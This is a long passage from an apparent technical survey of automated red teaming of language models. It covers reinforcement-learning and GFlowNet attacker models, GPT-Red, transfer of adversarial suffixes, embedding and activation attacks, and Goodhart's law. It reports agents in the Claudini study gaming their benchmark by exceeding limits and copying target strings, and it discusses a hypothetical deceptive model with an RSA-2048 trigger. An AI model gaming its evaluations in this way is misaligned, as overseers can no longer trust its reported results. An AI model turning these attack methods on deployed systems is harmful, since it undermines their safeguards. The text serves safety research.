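Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced this method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). The attacker writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a classifier scores the reply for toxicity. In the simplest version, the tester generates many prompts and keeps those that get replies the classifier scores as toxic. The tester can also use the scores to train the attacker, for example by reinforcement learning, so that it writes high-scoring prompts more often.

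Let π(θ) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt θ, with *J*(θ) again as the judge's average score. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write the usual training objective in this form:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi}\big[J(\theta)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\theta)}\right]$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is a reference model, normally the attacker before training. The second term penalizes drifting from natural text, and it grows when the attacker often generates prompts that the reference model would almost never generate.

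The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is high, the attacker's prompts stay varied but rarely work, and lowering it makes more of them work but also makes them more alike. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods typically achieved variety or effectiveness but rarely both.

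Variety among the attacker's prompts matters because developers train the target model on the successful ones. A target trained on a thousand rewordings of one attack may learn to resist only that attack.

### Why maximising reward leaves one attack

Suppose an attacker has three ways to get a limerick from a model that should never write one. It can ask for a story in which a character recites one, for a translation of a French one, or for a five-line birthday message. The replies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on average, respectively. Before training, the attacker uses each method a third of the time. The table shows the best mix of methods under different objectives, with each method simplified to a single prompt.

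| Objective | Story | Translation | Birthday | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Highest reward, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Highest reward, β = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% | 0.87 |
| Highest reward, β = 1 | 41% | 37% | 22% | 0.73 |
| In proportion to reward | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0.77 |

Without a penalty, the expected reward is a weighted average of the three methods' scores. Using any method other than the best one lowers this average, so a perfect optimiser would use only the story, which scores highest. Even if two methods tied for the highest score, the expected reward would be the same whether the attacker used one or both.

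Reinforcement learning usually compares each prompt's score with the average of the others. At first the average is 0.67, so training makes the translation, which scores 0.8, more common. Once the birthday message has disappeared, the average is above 0.8, so training makes the translation rarer even though its score hasn't changed. If the attacker stops using a method altogether, that method receives no more reward, so training can't bring it back.

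In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured this collapse on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained an attacker with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and had it write 1,024 prompts. About 92% succeeded, but they contained only three distinct attacks on average.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

A *GFlowNet* (generative flow network) learns to produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues applied this to red teaming in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming and safety tuning* (2024). For a prompt with reward *R*(θ), the loss is:

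$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \big(\log \pi(\theta) + \log Z - \log R(\theta)\big)^2$$

*Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only if π(θ) = *R*(θ)/*Z*, the mix in the last row of the table. In that example *Z* is 2.0, so if the attacker uses the story 90% of the time, the story's loss is (log 0.9 + log 2 − log 0.9)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.48. Training then makes the story less common, even though it scores highest.

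In practice, the reward also includes the reference model, so that the prompts stay natural:

$$R(\theta) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\theta)\, \exp\!\big(J(\theta)/\beta\big)$$

An attacker that samples in proportion to this reward is also the exact solution to the penalised objective above. With the same β, the two methods have the same ideal attacker, but they train towards it differently. Yun and colleagues point out that PPO learns from prompts the current attacker writes, while the GFlowNet loss can also learn from stored prompts. A rare success can then keep influencing training after the attacker stops producing it.

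Storage doesn't help with attacks the attacker has never found. Yun and colleagues report that GFlowNet attackers still concentrate on the easiest attacks. Sampling prompts in proportion to their score also favors attacks that can be worded in many ways. If the story has 1,000 wordings that score 0.9 and the translation has 10 that score 0.8, about 99% of the sampled prompts will use the story.

Kwon and colleagues blame some of the collapse on *Z*, which the program has to estimate during training. Their method compares two prompts at a time, so *Z* cancels out:

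$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \left(\log \frac{\pi(\theta_1)}{\pi(\theta_2)} - \log \frac{R(\theta_1)}{R(\theta_2)}\right)^2$$

They also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise. The table shows their results for 1,024 prompts per method. The success rate here is a share of prompts, not of requests as in the usual ASR.

| Training method | Successful prompts | Distinct attacks |
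|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Much of the improvement came from stopping the attacker from exploiting the judge. The judge sometimes gave gibberish a toxicity score of 0.2 or 0.3, so an attacker could settle on gibberish instead of finding real attacks. Without a safeguard, attackers trained with either the old or the new loss found no successful attacks. Multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability raised the counts to 14 distinct attacks with the old loss and 20 with the new one. A filter that gives zero reward to prompts containing very improbable tokens raised them to 67 and 108. Changing the safeguard therefore added 53 attacks with the old loss, and switching to the new loss added another 41.

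The filter is a drawback for a tester who wants to find every kind of weakness. GCG's suffixes often look like gibberish and still work, but an attacker model that gets no reward for improbable tokens will not learn to write such suffixes.

### Novelty bonuses and automatic goals

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy in *Curiosity-driven red-teaming for large language models* (2024). They add a bonus to the reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones. If an attacker has been using only the story, a bonus of 0.15 would raise the translation's reward to 0.95, above the story's 0.9.

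Later comparisons found little benefit from the novelty bonus. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, it sharply reduced attack success and added one distinct attack. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned targets on each method's prompts and then attacked them with every method. Targets trained on prompts from PPO with a novelty bonus resisted 83% of the attacks, compared with 81% for plain REINFORCE. Both groups used the bonus as a baseline for their own methods, so they may have tuned it less carefully.

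A bonus also depends on how the program measures difference. The usual measure is the cosine distance between the prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could be far apart on this measure and still belong to the same category of harm. In their examples, a GFlowNet attacker kept rewording a request to find somebody's home address.

Beutel and colleagues first generate a varied set of goals, then train an attacker to achieve each one. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using GPT-4T to brainstorm the goals and rewarding the attacker with both moderation models and rule-based rewards. The attacker can't earn a high average reward by repeating the easiest goal, because the reward depends on the goal it was given. But it can still use the same method for every goal, so the tester has to check the variety of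 methods separately.

### Retraining the target during the search

Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, changes the target instead of adding a bonus. After each round of attacker training, it fine-tunes the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far, then resets the attacker to its original weights and trains it again. In the limerick example, fine-tuning the target might cut the story's score from 0.9 to 0.05. An attacker that samples in proportion to score would then use the story 4% of the time, the translation 70% and the birthday message 26%.

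The tests covered four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Variety kept growing for about five rounds and then levelled off. For the smallest target, fine-tuning added 1 hour 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training, an increase of 6%.

The abstract reports that cross-attack success rose "from 0.07% to 31.28%", a gain of more than 400 times, but the two figures come from different targets. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time on a target trained to resist the ordinary GFlowNet attacker. In the reverse test, the GFlowNet attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time on a target trained to resist Active Attacks. The difference is good evidence that Active Attacks covered more weaknesses, but the ratio means little because a few extra successes in the reverse test would change it greatly.

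This remedy requires permission to fine-tune the target, which testers of commercial models may not have. The later prompts also come from attacks on a modified model, so a tester who wants to know about the original model should run them on it before counting them.

### What attackers learned in 2026

The judge's design can affect what the attacker learns as much as the training algorithm does. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, April 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter attacker trained to pursue any goal described in words. A larger model wrote five yes-or-no questions for each training goal, and a judge used them to decide whether the target's reply achieved it. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed attack and −0.2 for an unreadable output.

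Inspection of samples revealed no significant cases of reward exploitation. It was more common in earlier experiments, which used one goal and one fixed detector at a time. For example, the malware detector only checked whether a reply contained code, so the attacker learned to make a vague request for a security script, and an ordinary code snippet counted as a success. Some attackers also learned to copy an example from their own instructions.

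This suggests that varied rubrics make exploitation harder, since a trick that satisfies one set of questions may fail another. But the two experiments also differed in the number of goals and the detail of the attacker's instructions, so the judge may not be the only cause. Success rose from 34% to 85% on the training goals, which were scored with the same kind of rubric, but only from 21% to 29% on new goals, which were scored with fixed detectors. Part of this gap could arise because new goals are harder and the detectors also make mistakes, but some of the larger gain could reflect errors in the rubrics that inspection missed.

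On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. A diversity bonus improved both variety and success on new goals in one configuration but made training collapse in another.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw a clearer loss of variety in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the attacker write several prompts for the same request and rewards those that score above the group's average. Attackers trained this way converged on a narrow set of framings, mostly requests for help with a thriller or crime novel. The best attacker, with 14 billion parameters and up to five turns of conversation, succeeded on 90% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4.1, compared with 59% before training.

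The reward they used also gives partial credit for harmless replies. A judge rates how well the reply matches the request (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*), each from 0 to 10:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A detailed, relevant and completely harmless reply can therefore receive a reward of 10 × (0 + 10)/200 = 0.5. A separate HarmBench classifier measured the final success rates, so they are less likely to merely reflect this loophole.

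Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to restore variety by making the attacker's choice of tokens less predictable. A bonus for unpredictability raised the average embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 84% to 73%. The new prompts mentioned documentaries and training courses instead of novels, but still hid the request inside a harmless scenario. A stronger bonus produced incoherent text. A second technique left both the success rate and embedding distance almost unchanged. They conclude that the reward has to account for differences in strategy, because varying the tokens mostly changes the wording.

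In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), Tava reproduced the loss of diversity with a different target, Phi-4-mini, which was also trained between rounds. The reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Across three runs, the average distance between attacks on the same request fell to 61–63% of its original value, while success on the first attempt against the original target rose from at most 4% to 58–85%.

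The attacks also became longer, and longer prompts tend to be closer together on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the figures rose to between 68% and 72%. In two of the runs, variety increased before it declined, so a tester who stopped early would have missed the decline. Tava did no comparison run with a fixed target or a different reward, so the study doesn't show what caused the decline. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, which can make the decline look more certain than it is.

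Two runs also ended with very different mixes of strategies despite keeping similar shares of their original embedding distance, 64% and 62%. In the first, 79% of successful attacks used a fictional or hypothetical framing. In the second, the largest family of strategies accounted for 32%, and three others for between 17% and 30% each. A tester should therefore read a sample of the prompts and count the strategies as well as reporting an average distance.

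Both of these studies retrained the target, as Active Attacks does, but their attacks still lost variety. This may be because their attackers kept their weights between rounds, while Active Attacks resets the attacker's weights and trains the target on all the successful prompts. No experiment has tested the reset separately.

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the largest trained attacker described publicly. OpenAI trained the attacker and a varied group of targets at the same time, mainly on prompt injection (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). It rewarded the attacker for causing a valid failure, such as getting the target to follow an instruction hidden in an email. It rewarded the targets for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so a target could not score well by refusing everything.

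A rule for each scenario defines what the attacker may change and what counts as success. Invalid attacks earn no reward (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). In some tasks, a program can check success exactly, such as whether the target revealed a secret PIN, so the reward is very close to the true objective. Jailbreaks need a judge to score how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The researchers therefore reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to translate or reword it.

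The paper also proposes training against many targets to keep the attacks varied. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many targets that were robust to different attacks, the attacker learned to probe each one for its weaknesses. When the researchers tried attacks written for one of nine targets on the other eight, some failed, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each target.

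GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios outside its training, compared with 13% for human testers. Training explains only part of the gap, since Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without this training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and beat them when it could try attacks on the target first. On ten other tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

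OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to its post, GPT-5.6 Sol resists all but 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack is part of the user's message. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Attacks that disguise instructions as the target's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10% of the time. OpenAI reports no loss of general capability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

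The 0.05% figure measures GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red, the attacker used in its training. In tests with attacks and types of task that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Those tests deliberately included the strongest attacks, and some contained scoring errors, so the true failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower than in these tests. Still, the difference shows that training against GPT-Red protected the model less well against unfamiliar attacks than against familiar ones.

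### When a trained attacker is worth its cost

An attacker takes many queries to train but needs few for each later request. Each of Tava's runs sent 36,864 attacks to the target during training, and then eight attempts per request were enough to break all 26 test requests. *ECHO*'s search needed an average of 877 queries per request on Llama 2 7B. If those figures applied to the same target, the two methods would have used the same number of queries after 36,864/(877 − 8), or about 42 requests. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to update the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues used four data-center GPUs for theirs, while OpenAI used roughly as much compute on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

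Training an attacker model makes most sense for a developer who tests many kinds of request, repeats the tests on each new model, or needs a steady supply of attacks for safety training. To test for one behaviour, a search on individual prompts usually takes fewer resources. An untrained attacker that can query the target is also worth trying, since it may already find the easier weaknesses.

A weak judge is a reason to delay full training of the attacker, because an attacker that learns one of the judge's errors can exploit it in thousands of prompts, while a search on one prompt can exploit it only once. Before a full run, the tester can train the attacker briefly, read the highest-scoring replies, and fix the reward if many of them are harmless.

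## Searching on an easier model, input space or task

A tester can make the search easier by replacing the model, the input space or the task, as well as the score that guides the search. An open model provides gradients that testers can't get from a commercial one. A continuous input space lets the search follow those gradients directly, and a task such as making the model output random words has an exact test of success. In each case, the search may succeed on the substitute by using something that the original problem lacks.

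### Attacks found on a surrogate model

Zou and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes that lowered the affirmative-prefix loss on several open models at once. They then added these suffixes to 388 new harmful requests and sent the requests to commercial models of the time. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
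| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna models (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row allows four attempts per request, and the PaLM 2 column counts a success if any of eight replies complied. Even so, a search that never queried GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 produced a single suffix that made each of them comply with about a third of requests. Adding the Guanaco models to the search helped greatly on Claude 1 but not on GPT-4, and the attacks almost never worked on Claude 2.

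Zou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna was a good surrogate for the GPT models because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) make the point more generally in *PAL*, noting that open models share architectures and web data with each other, and that many were trained on the replies of the commercial models an attacker wants to break.

These results led people to believe that such suffixes work on almost any model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models by measuring how much a suffix raised the success rate above that of the request alone. On average, suffixes from the same Vicuna and Guanaco models did not raise the success rate on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B, but they worked on some other models, such as MPT 7B. Meade and colleagues also reproduced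 the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

All the models with zero rise had safety training based on human or model preferences between answers. Most of the models that broke had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. One exception is OpenChat 3.5, which resisted despite having no preference training for safety.

Meade and colleagues also report that suffixes found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. But even suffixes optimised directly on the 13B model raised the attack success rate by only four points on average. The search there had found little that could transfer, so the failures are weaker evidence against transfer than they seem.

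*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that transfer also depends on direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more strongly aligned model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. A tester might therefore prefer a surrogate that refuses at least as firmly as the target, though a search on such a surrogate is more likely to fail.

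### When more search makes transfer worse

The target's loss for a prompt θ equals the surrogate's loss plus a difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{surrogate}}(\theta) + d(\theta)$$

The search lowers the surrogate's loss without accounting for *d*. Suppose that halfway through a run, a suffix has a surrogate loss of 1.0 and *d* is 0.5, so the target's loss is 1.5. By the end, the search has cut the surrogate loss to 0.3 by using quirks of the surrogate, but *d* has grown to 2.0, so the target's loss has risen to 2.3.

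Zou and colleagues saw this pattern when they searched on four models at once. Success on commercial models rose during the first half of the run, as the loss fell steeply, then declined while the loss kept falling slowly. Their main results used the lowest-loss suffix from each run, so an earlier suffix might have done better.

A similar effect appears when a suffix optimized for one request is used on others. In *AnchorRep* (2026), suffixes with a final GCG loss of 1.5 or more succeeded on 71.3% of other requests, more than suffixes with lower losses did. The most widely effective suffix had a loss of 2.04 and worked on 93.1% of other requests. Too much search may explain this, but so may differences between the requests, since a suffix for a difficult request can end with a high loss and still be a strong attack on easier ones.

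### Letting the target confirm

If the tester can query the target, the surrogate only has to suggest prompts. The attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, also named PAL, works this way. At each step, it uses the surrogate's gradient to choose token swaps and the surrogate's loss to discard the weakest candidates. It then scores the remaining candidates on the target and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A poor suggestion from the surrogate wastes a query but can't be mistaken for progress on the target.

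The table shows success on 50 requests, with up to 25,000 queries per request. Two people read the replies and counted an attack as successful if at least one reply was clearly harmful and useful to an attacker. TAP is the tree search described earlier, in which a second language model writes the prompts.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 4% | 80% | 58% |
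| Random swaps, no surrogate | 26% | – | – |
| PAL | 48% | 78% | 70% |
| PAL, with the surrogate retrained during the search | 42% | 84% | 74% |

With the surrogate, random swaps succeeded on 11 more requests against Llama 2, a gain of 22 percentage points, but the estimated cost of a first success rose from $0.60 to $1.54. Retraining the surrogate on the target's replies should have made the two models more alike, but it raised some results and lowered others, by at most three requests. TAP's figures for Llama 2 and the older GPT-3.5 come from an earlier paper with a slightly different definition of success.

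PAL corrects for the difference between models but keeps the affirmative prefix as its proxy. On the newer GPT-3.5, only 6 of 37 successful attacks produced the exact prefix. The others varied the wording or went straight to the content, so the proxy was overconstrained. A search that stopped only at an exact match would have missed most of the successes.

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test, in which the target had to output an exact string. When the search ran only on Vicuna 13B and the resulting prompts were sent to Vicuna 7B, none of the strings appeared. The success rate was 38.8% when the 7B model chose among the 13B model's suggestions, and 79.1% when the 7B model also supplied the suggestions. The 13B model's suggestions were therefore useful, even though the prompts found by searching on it alone failed on the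 target.

A surrogate therefore doesn't need to refuse the same requests as the target. To attack a version of GPT-3.5, Hayase and colleagues used a Mistral model with no safety training, which would be useless for finding jailbreaks that transfer. With a budget of 20 cents per string, they got GPT-3.5 to output 86% of 574 harmful strings. Much of this success came from the starting prompt, which repeated the wanted string. For 28% of strings, that prompt worked without any search. When the researchers started from random text instead, they succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings.

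A tester can also drop the surrogate. Hayase and colleagues modified GCG to try one swap at each position and then concentrate on the most promising position. Even with random swaps and no gradients, this version beat the original GCG by about 30% on Vicuna 7B for the same number of queries. They also attacked OpenAI's content-moderation classifier this way. After 2,000 requests, they had one suffix that left 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings unflagged. The effect is large even though the classifier missed about a third of the full set without a suffix. The search used the classifier's own scores, which are very close to the true objective of avoiding a flag.

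Most of these methods depend on token probabilities. Companies can restrict access to these, and OpenAI did so in March 2024, which made Hayase and colleagues' original technique obsolete and its replacement much more expensive. A tester who sees only text can score replies with a judge or rely on transfer alone. Transfer alone requires few resources but can fail completely, as it did when *ECHO*'s best prompts for Llama 2 were tried on GPT-5.4.

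### Inputs between real words

With white-box access, the tester can search an easier input space instead of using an easier model. A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, before processing it. A search can adjust those numbers directly, following the gradient in small steps as an attack on an image does. Most of the points it passes through lie between the embeddings of actual tokens, so they don't correspond to any text.

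If *E* is the set of all such inputs of a given length and *T* is the set of real token sequences, then *E* contains *T*, and the lowest possible losses satisfy:

$$\min_{e \in E} \mathcal{L}(e) \;\le\; \min_{\theta \in T} \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

So a low loss in the larger space is an optimistic estimate of what real prompts can achieve. Suppose the search finds a point 60% of the way from "hat" to "cat" that gives a loss of 0.2. Rounding it to "cat" might raise the loss to 4, because the attack depended on the exact mixture.

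Early attacks of this type failed at the rounding step. In Zou and colleagues' exact-string test, described earlier, two continuous methods, PEZ and GBDA, succeeded on none of the strings, while GCG succeeded on most. Later methods do better by pushing each mixture towards a single token during the search instead of rounding it only at the end. *Claudini*, which compares attacks on random strings, reports an average loss of 4.47 over five models for one of these methods, almost the same as GCG's 4.43. PEZ and GBDA both have losses of about 11. Searching in the continuous space can therefore work, provided the tester measures success on real tokens.

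Even a sequence of real tokens may change when it is written as text and tokenized again. A search might choose the tokens "lim" and "erick", but the target's software could read "limerick" as a single token. Hayase and colleagues guard against this by converting each candidate to text and back before scoring it, and they saw no loss of success. The attacks in *Claudini* use token IDs throughout, including in the final test, so some might fail if an attacker had to type them.

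### Searching over descriptions

In *adversarial training*, an adversary looks for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, and training then penalises the behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for cases where the adversary cannot construct such an input. The proposal removes the need for a real input.

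Christiano's example is a deceptive model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody has publicly factored. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, while the adversary would have to find them. The bad behaviour would never appear in training, but it could appear once somebody published the factors. The same problem arises whenever a condition is easier to recognise than to produce.

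In *relaxed adversarial training*, the adversary only has to describe a kind of input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description.

Christiano sets two conditions for this to work. It must remain easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and the adversary must easily be able to find any pseudo-input on which the model would behave unacceptably. These conditions are in tension. Allowing more descriptions makes the adversary's job easier, but a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" assumes the bad behaviour, so no model could pass.

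Hubinger handles this by weighting each description by how likely it is to come up. For a description α, the probability of unacceptable behaviour on an input in actual use is at least:

$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \;\ge\; P(\alpha)\; P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha)$$

Here *P*(α) is the probability that such an input fits the description. The adversary looks for the description that maximises the product. If one input in a million will contain the factors, and the model misbehaves on 90% of those, the product is 0.9 in a million. Descriptions that assume the bad behaviour no longer cause a problem, because their *P*(α) is close to zero for a safe model.

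Hubinger acknowledges that the difficulty remains in another form. The adversary can now offer the description "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably". The second probability is then 1, and the overseer has to estimate the first, which is the original problem. The overseer can't do this by running the model, because nobody has the factors to give the model as input. It has to examine the model's internals to work out what the model would do if given them.

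Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance without much better tools for understanding a model's internal workings. The hardest requirement is that there must be a capable model that the overseer can verify is acceptable with high confidence. Relaxed adversarial training is a different kind of substitution from a surrogate model because a tester can check a transferred prompt by sending it to the target, but may never be able to check a description.

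### Changing the model's internal activations

*Latent Adversarial Training*, a later online post, builds on the contrast between searching for inputs and searching for more general descriptions. In the method of that name, the adversary changes the model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute while reading a prompt. If *h* stands for the activations, δ for the change and *w* for the model's weights, training solves:

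$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(h + \delta;\, w)$$

Here the loss is high when the model behaves badly. The adversary picks the worst change of size ε or less, and training adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. Both steps can use gradients, which makes this far more practical than asking an overseer to judge descriptions.

In the RSA-2048 example, the model must represent somewhere in its activations whether its input contains the factors. An adversary that switches this representation on could trigger the bad behaviour without factoring the number.

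The search is likely to find activations that no prompt can produce. With a large ε, the adversary can push even a safe model into strange states, and training may then use capacity to guard against dangers that don't exist. If ε is small, the adversary may never reach the state that matters. Testers also can't see from a change in activations what a dangerous input would look like, as they could from a description. The method is thus better suited to training a model than to measuring how easily users could jailbreak it. The same caution applies to Biroli's forecasts of success at very large budgets, which came mostly from adding noise to activations.

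Attacks on a model's internal representations are also tied to the model on which the tester finds them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that these attacks fail to transfer to other models in cases where attacks on the input data succeed. This makes sense because two models can take the same text as input but may represent it differently internally.

### Practising on random text

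The third substitution changes the task. In *Claudini*, AI agents designed attack algorithms, mainly using the task of making models output random strings of tokens. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 started with the code and results of 33 published methods. It wrote a new search algorithm, measured the loss the algorithm reached within a fixed amount of compute, and used the result to write the next version. The agent didn't write attack prompts itself.

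Random text is useful for this purpose because measuring success requires no judge, only a check that the output matches the target. The strings also have no meaning, so an algorithm can't do well by exploiting how a model tends to respond to a particular topic or phrase.

On Qwen2.5 7B, after about a hundred versions, the agent's best algorithm reached a tenth of the loss that the best published method reached with automated tuning. The lead was smaller when averaged over five models (a loss of 1.85 against 2.51). On Llama 2 7B, the agent's two best algorithms did no better than ordinary GCG, even though the agent had used that model during development.

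The researchers then tried the algorithms on a more realistic task, prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist it. The attack had to make the model output one fixed, harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline. This is good evidence that developing algorithms on random text makes them better at forcing a model to output chosen text. It doesn't show that they are better at eliciting harmful content, where much of the difficulty is choosing which text to force.

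A method's ranking on random strings may not match its ranking at producing harmful responses. On random strings, the judge-guided version of GCG had an average loss of about 16, far worse than GCG's 4.43, yet Geisler and colleagues found that it clearly beat GCG at producing harmful responses. To run it on random text, *Claudini* had to replace the judge with a count of matching tokens and simplify how the method chooses responses, which removed most of what made it effective. *Claudini* warns that a poor result on this task doesn't mean that a method is weak.

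### One training query and forty new ones

In another experiment, the agents attacked a real target directly but practised on only one example. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and the attack had to make it classify a harmful message as safe. The researchers then tested five methods on 40 new harmful queries.

| Method | Loss, training query | Loss, new queries | Success, new queries |
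|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

Ranking the methods by loss on the training query nearly reversed their order by success rate. The method with the lowest loss had the lowest success rate, and the two with the highest losses succeeded most often. The rank correlation between loss and success was +0.8, but a useful loss should correlate negatively with success. When loss was measured on the new queries, the correlation was −1, so the loss was a good proxy for success and the problem was measuring it on a single example.

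Five methods are too few to establish a general rule. The researchers also chose the agent's best method from each run by its success on these same 40 queries, which probably inflates both figures. An appendix lists the first run's success rate as 40% instead of 75%. With that figure, ranking the methods by loss on new queries would no longer match ranking them by success rate. The second run's method beats the published methods by a wide margin whichever figure is right.

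### How the agents gamed the benchmark

In the first run on the safeguard model, the agent stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions and began to cheat. It lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, tried many random starting points and kept the best, and started each attempt from the best suffix of the previous one. The last trick got around the compute budget because each attempt benefited from compute used in earlier ones. The reported training loss fell from 1.19 for the best legitimate version to 0.03, but the gain disappeared on new queries.

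The researchers could catch this with held-out queries because the tricks were specific to the training query. In the random-text task, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that works for any random string, so such a check could not catch it. The prompt was longer than the string that the model had to output. Within eight attempts, the agent noticed that it could put the string into the starting prompt, so that the model only had to copy it.

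| GPT-5.5's algorithm | Loss, new random strings | Success, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| With the shortcut | 0.04 | Below 82% |
| Without the shortcut | 2.10 | 92% |

The shortcut had the lowest loss of any agent's algorithm on new strings, well below the 0.26 that Claude's best algorithm reached. On prompt injection, the shortcut did worse than the tuned baseline. GPT-5.5's legitimate algorithm did better than the baseline, even though its loss was about 50 times the shortcut's. The researchers excluded the shortcut from their main comparison and told the agent not to use it.

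Hayase and colleagues deliberately used much the same trick as the starting prompt for their attack on GPT-3.5. It was legitimate there because they wanted the model to output particular strings. In *Claudini*, the strings stood in for other tasks, and copying them taught the agent nothing about those tasks. New examples of the practice task can reveal an algorithm that has overfitted its training examples. But to find a shortcut in the practice task itself, the tester has to hold out some cases from the real task and run the leading algorithms on them before choosing one.

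## How search comes to exploit the proxy

The agents that gamed *Claudini*'s benchmark could rewrite their own algorithms, but a search needs far less freedom to reach a high score without eliciting a harmful response. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. The usual, simpler version of *Goodhart's law* is that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

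*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal, and notes that they often occur together. Each has a counterpart in red teaming, though some fit better than others.

### Four ways a proxy fails

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score also chooses lucky errors. If the goal *G* and the error *ε* are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected goal at a proxy score of *m* is:

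$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}\; m$$

If the proxy's error varies as much as the goal, a prompt that scores 2 on the proxy averages only 1 on the goal. Prompts with higher scores are still better on average, but by only half the difference in score.

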